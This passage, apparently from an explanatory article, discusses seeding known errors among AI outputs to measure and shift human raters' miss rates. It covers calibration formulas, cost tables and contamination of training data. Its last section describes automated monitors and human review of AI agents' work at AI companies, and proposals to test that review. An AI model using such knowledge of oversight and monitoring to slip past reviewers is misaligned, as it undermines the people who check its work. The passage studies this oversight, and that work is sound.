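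The majority vote was most accurate, at 87.7%, when "matching" and "not matching" were about equally common among the known answers, compared with 85% when the known answers resembled the real mix. But Le and colleagues report no significance test for this gap of less than 3 percentage points, and only 17 to 37 workers per mix passed the initial training. The share of irrelevant results also varied between the mixes. The study therefore gives stronger evidence that known answers influence workers than that an even mix is best.

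### Correcting the answers afterwards

Epping and colleagues also used the pictures with known answers to correct people's judgments afterward. This worked well even in the groups that saw no extra blasts.

Individuals missed no fewer blasts when they gave probabilities. But when the researchers averaged nine people's probabilities for each picture, the miss rate was far lower than the 28% they got by combining nine yes-or-no answers. Averaging preserves the difference between an answer of 45% and an answer of 5%, which would both count as "no" in a vote.

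The averages were still too low. The researchers corrected them with a curve fitted to the known-answer pictures:

ln(f/(1 − f)) = α · ln(p/(1 − p)) + β

Here p is the original probability and f is the corrected one. The number β moves all the probabilities up or down, and α pushes them towards or away from the extremes. For example, with α = 3 and β = 2.8, an average of 36% becomes about 75%, and an average of 10% becomes about 2%.

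Correcting each person's answers separately raised the individual miss rate to about 60%. Correcting the group's averages as well brought the miss rate down to about 9%, with false alarms on about 3% of normal cells. This is probably because several weak suspicions together amount to strong evidence. Suppose nine people know that 20% of cells are blasts, and each puts the chance that a particular cell is one at 35%. Each estimate is sensible and below one half, but if their impressions were fully independent, together they would make a blast almost certain. Real impressions overlap, so the true chance is lower, but about three quarters of the pictures with an uncorrected average between 29% and 43% showed blasts.

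The benefit carried over to image classifiers trained on the labels. In the groups with 20% blasts among the known answers, classifiers trained on the corrected labels missed the fewest blasts. Those trained on yes-or-no labels missed 24% of blasts, slightly fewer than the labels themselves had missed, so a model does not necessarily reproduce all of its labellers' misses. But the classifiers' probabilities were less well calibrated than the labels they were trained on.

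This method would suit short outputs that several people can judge cheaply. Paying nine people to read the same long report would cost far more than paying them to look at a cell. The field experiment also had a prevalence of 20%, well above the error rate of a good model on many tasks.

### What 237 seeded errors would achieve

Suppose 10 of 1,000 real outputs are wrong. Suppose also that the rater has a d′ of 2, treats misses and false alarms as equally bad, and always uses the best cut-off for the whole stream, including the seeds. The figures in the table are calculated from the earlier formula for the best cut-off, not measured.

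| Seeded errors per 1,000 real outputs | Prevalence in the whole stream | Real errors caught, of 10 | Correct outputs rejected, of 990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 42 | 5% | 3.2 | 7 |
| 100 | 10% | 4.6 | 18 |
| 237 | 20% | 6.2 | 45 |
| 980 | 50% | 8.4 | 157 |

Raising prevalence from 1% to 20% takes about 237 seeded errors. The rater then catches about 5 more real errors and wrongly rejects about 44 more correct outputs. At two minutes per output, reading the seeded errors takes about eight hours, or an hour and a half for each extra real error caught. Preparing the seeded errors takes additional time.

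If a miss and a false rejection are equally bad, planting errors at this rate does more harm than good, because total mistakes on real outputs rise from about 10 to 49. Leaving reading time aside, it is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about eight times as bad as a false rejection. The tradeoff is best for the first few planted errors. Raising prevalence from 1% to 5% adds about 3 false rejections for each extra error caught, while raising it from 10% to 20% adds about 17.

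Real raters may gain less, because people usually adjust their cut-off too little. The rater in the opening example missed 30% of errors at 1% prevalence and 16% at 20%. With the same 237 seeds, that rater would catch only one or two more real errors and make about 90 more false rejections.

People in the dot experiment by Zheng and colleagues adjusted much less to rewards than to likelihood. Planting errors changes how often errors appear, so it might influence raters who hardly respond to instructions or bonuses. Asking raters to worry more about misses, or paying them more for each error they catch, would be simpler but might have less effect.

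Seeds could also make people check for too long. In Lijo's example, if seeds raised the share of wrong drafts from 1% to 20%, a checker who treated them as real would spend about 15 minutes longer on each draft. Including the time spent on the seeds, that adds about 310 hours for every 1,000 real drafts and catches eight more real errors. That is about 39 hours per extra error caught, nearly four times the 10 hours lost when an error is missed. In this model, seeding makes sense only if raters were checking too little to begin with, for instance because they trusted the AI too much or because missed errors harm someone else.

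The false rejections do less damage if rejected outputs go to a second reader instead of being discarded. In that case, an employer might do better to skip the seeds and ask raters how suspicious each output looks. With a d′ of 2, the 237 most suspicious of the 1,000 real outputs would contain about nine of the ten errors, and a second reader could go through them in the same eight hours. But the second reader would have to do something the first rater didn't, such as looking up facts the first rater took on trust.

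Planting errors looks more worthwhile when raters' approvals are used to train a model. If planted errors raised prevalence to 20%, the gap between approval rates for correct and incorrect outputs would return to the wide one seen when errors are common, and the model would get a much clearer signal from the real outputs.

Raters who get no feedback might need planted errors for the opposite reason, to reduce false rejections. If they start counting more things as errors when clear errors become rare, a steady supply of clear errors should keep borderline outputs from looking worse by comparison. Nobody appears to have tested this.

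### Measuring the miss rate

Even if planted errors did not change raters' behaviour, they would still show how many errors raters miss. American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* reports that the consultant Leigh Coney advises companies to occasionally insert errors into AI outputs, track whether reviewers catch them and share the results anonymously with the whole team.

An employer can easily count false rejections without planting errors, by re-examining whatever raters reject. Misses are harder to count because they are scattered among the approvals. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes the same difficulty with an AI system that looks for mistakes in research papers. The system flagged 316 possible mistakes, and people could check whether each one was real. To find out what the system missed, the researchers planted 90 mistakes in 15 copies of papers and counted how many it found.

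If raters miss 30 of 100 seeded errors, the 95% confidence interval for their miss rate runs from roughly 21% to 39%. The employer can then estimate how many real errors got through:

real errors in the stream ≈ real errors caught / (1 − miss rate)

If raters caught 7 real errors, there were probably about 10 in total, so they missed about 3. The interval gives a range of 2 to 4 or 5 missed errors, and chance variation in the number caught widens it further. To find the missed errors directly, the employer would have to recheck more than 900 approved outputs.

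If a rater judges 100 outputs a day and 2% of them are seeded errors, it takes 50 working days for the rater to see 100 seeded errors. An employer can get a miss rate for a team of 25 from the same number in two days, but that rate will not show which members have stopped checking.

Seeded errors also lower the miss rate they are meant to measure. Adding 10 to a stream of 1,000 outputs that already has 10 errors doubles the prevalence to about 2%. By the formula, this lowers the ideal rater's miss rate from 90% to 83%. Epping and colleagues recommend keeping two sets of known-answer items, one at the real prevalence to measure performance and another with feedback, at a prevalence chosen to correct people's bias. At an error rate of 1%, however, the first set needs 10,000 items to include 100 errors.

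### Seeds that differ from natural errors

The measurement works only if raters miss planted errors about as often as real ones. Suppose raters catch 90% of the planted errors but only 5 of 10 real ones. The estimated total would be 5 divided by 0.9, or about 5.6 real errors, which implies that raters missed fewer than one when they missed 5.

*When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) studied 917 students who used an AI assistant to write short programs. The system replaced the assistant's working code with a version containing a small bug, and showed students failing code unchanged. Students succeeded on their next attempt more often when the bug was planted than when it was the assistant's own.

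But students saw the results of failed tests in both cases, so the study measured how well they repaired bugs, not whether they noticed them. Natural bugs also often came from badly worded requests, whereas the system planted bugs only when a request had produced working code. The result shows that planted and natural errors can differ a good deal, but not that planted ones are easier to spot.

Omissions are a particular problem because they are hard to plant. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, cite three audits in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors in AI-written clinical notes. When they tried to remove every trace of a fact from a note, 55 of 126 attempts failed their checks, mostly because the fact survived elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. Planting only false statements would be easier, but an employer who did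 so would learn little about how often raters miss omissions.

Omissions can also be the hardest errors to catch, at least for AI systems. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, and together they caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. Litvak notes that nobody knows how the planted errors compare with those in real papers.

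A partial answer is to plant mistakes that a model really made. Mistakes that raters caught in the past are easy to collect, but they are bound to be the more visible ones. Mistakes that users reported later, or that a slow audit with access to the sources found, would better represent what raters miss. The employer should also report a separate miss rate for each kind of error. In the letter searches by Becker and colleagues, planting Ts did not improve detection of Os, so the planted errors need to be varied to improve detection as well as to measure it.

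Known-correct items need the same care. Fox and colleagues audited 98 reference notes written by clinicians and found that every note had at least one material discrepancy with the consultation transcript. If such a note were planted as a known-correct item, a rater who correctly rejected it could lose pay.

### Raters who recognise seeds, and seeds that escape

Le and colleagues warn that people who do the same task repeatedly can learn the known-answer items. Raters might also notice that seeds differ in style or always contain exactly one mistake. If they recognised a quarter of the seeds on sight and missed 40% of the others, their measured miss rate would be 30%, although they would still miss 40% of real errors.

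Employers can reduce this risk by using each seed only once per rater and having the same model write the seeded and real outputs. They could also occasionally ask raters to pick out the seeds from a mixed set. If raters do no better than chance, the seeds are probably well disguised. Telling raters that seeds exist is fair, and it may keep them careful if they can't tell which outputs are seeded.

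Seeds can also end up in training data. In the example with 237 seeds, the rater approves about 90 of them but only 4 of the real errors. If the seeds stayed in the training data, the model would earn rewards for about 94 wrong outputs instead of 4. Epping and colleagues avoided this by training their classifiers only on the other pictures. An employer can do the same by keeping a separate list of seeds and removing them before anyone trains a model, calculates its error rate or sends its outputs to a user. The list must be complete, because nobody will recognise a good seed by reading it.

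### Testing the people who review AI agents

AI companies increasingly use AI agents for their own research, with automated monitors that flag suspicious activity for people to review. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes that companies measure this review by planting known flaws in the agents' work under controlled conditions and reporting the share that neither the monitors nor the human reviewers caught. As precedents, the report cites airport threat projection and the testing of clinical laboratories, which must process samples whose results are known to the regulator but not to them.

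Companies have already tested their automated monitors this way. In November 2026, Pistillo and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet run, or at least published, a comparable test of the human reviewers. They also cite Anthropic's statement that it had not extensively evaluated its human review step.

At Anthropic, monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' work a week, and people review about 50 of them. A planted error would seldom reach a person, so the miss rate for the whole process would depend mostly on the monitors and on which flags are passed on. To measure the reviewers, Anthropic would also have to plant errors in their queue. At five a week, planting 100 errors would take 20 weeks.

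Pistillo and colleagues suggest a similar test for the people who approve major decisions, such as whether to release a model. The company would plant flawed proposals from AI agents and count how many the decision-makers reject. Such decisions are rare, so the count would stay too small to give a precise miss rate. Pistillo and colleagues add that reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test, so the results probably make review look better than it is.

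Seeded errors show how much reviewers miss, but not whether they understood what they approved. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose testing understanding directly. Independent auditors would ask the people responsible for a piece of AI research to explain it without help from an AI, much as in a thesis defence, and work on it would stop if they could not. Such an audit could help explain a high miss rate. Reviewers who understand the work but miss seeded flaws may need more frequent seeds or more time, whereas those who can't follow it would miss many flaws even if flaws were common.
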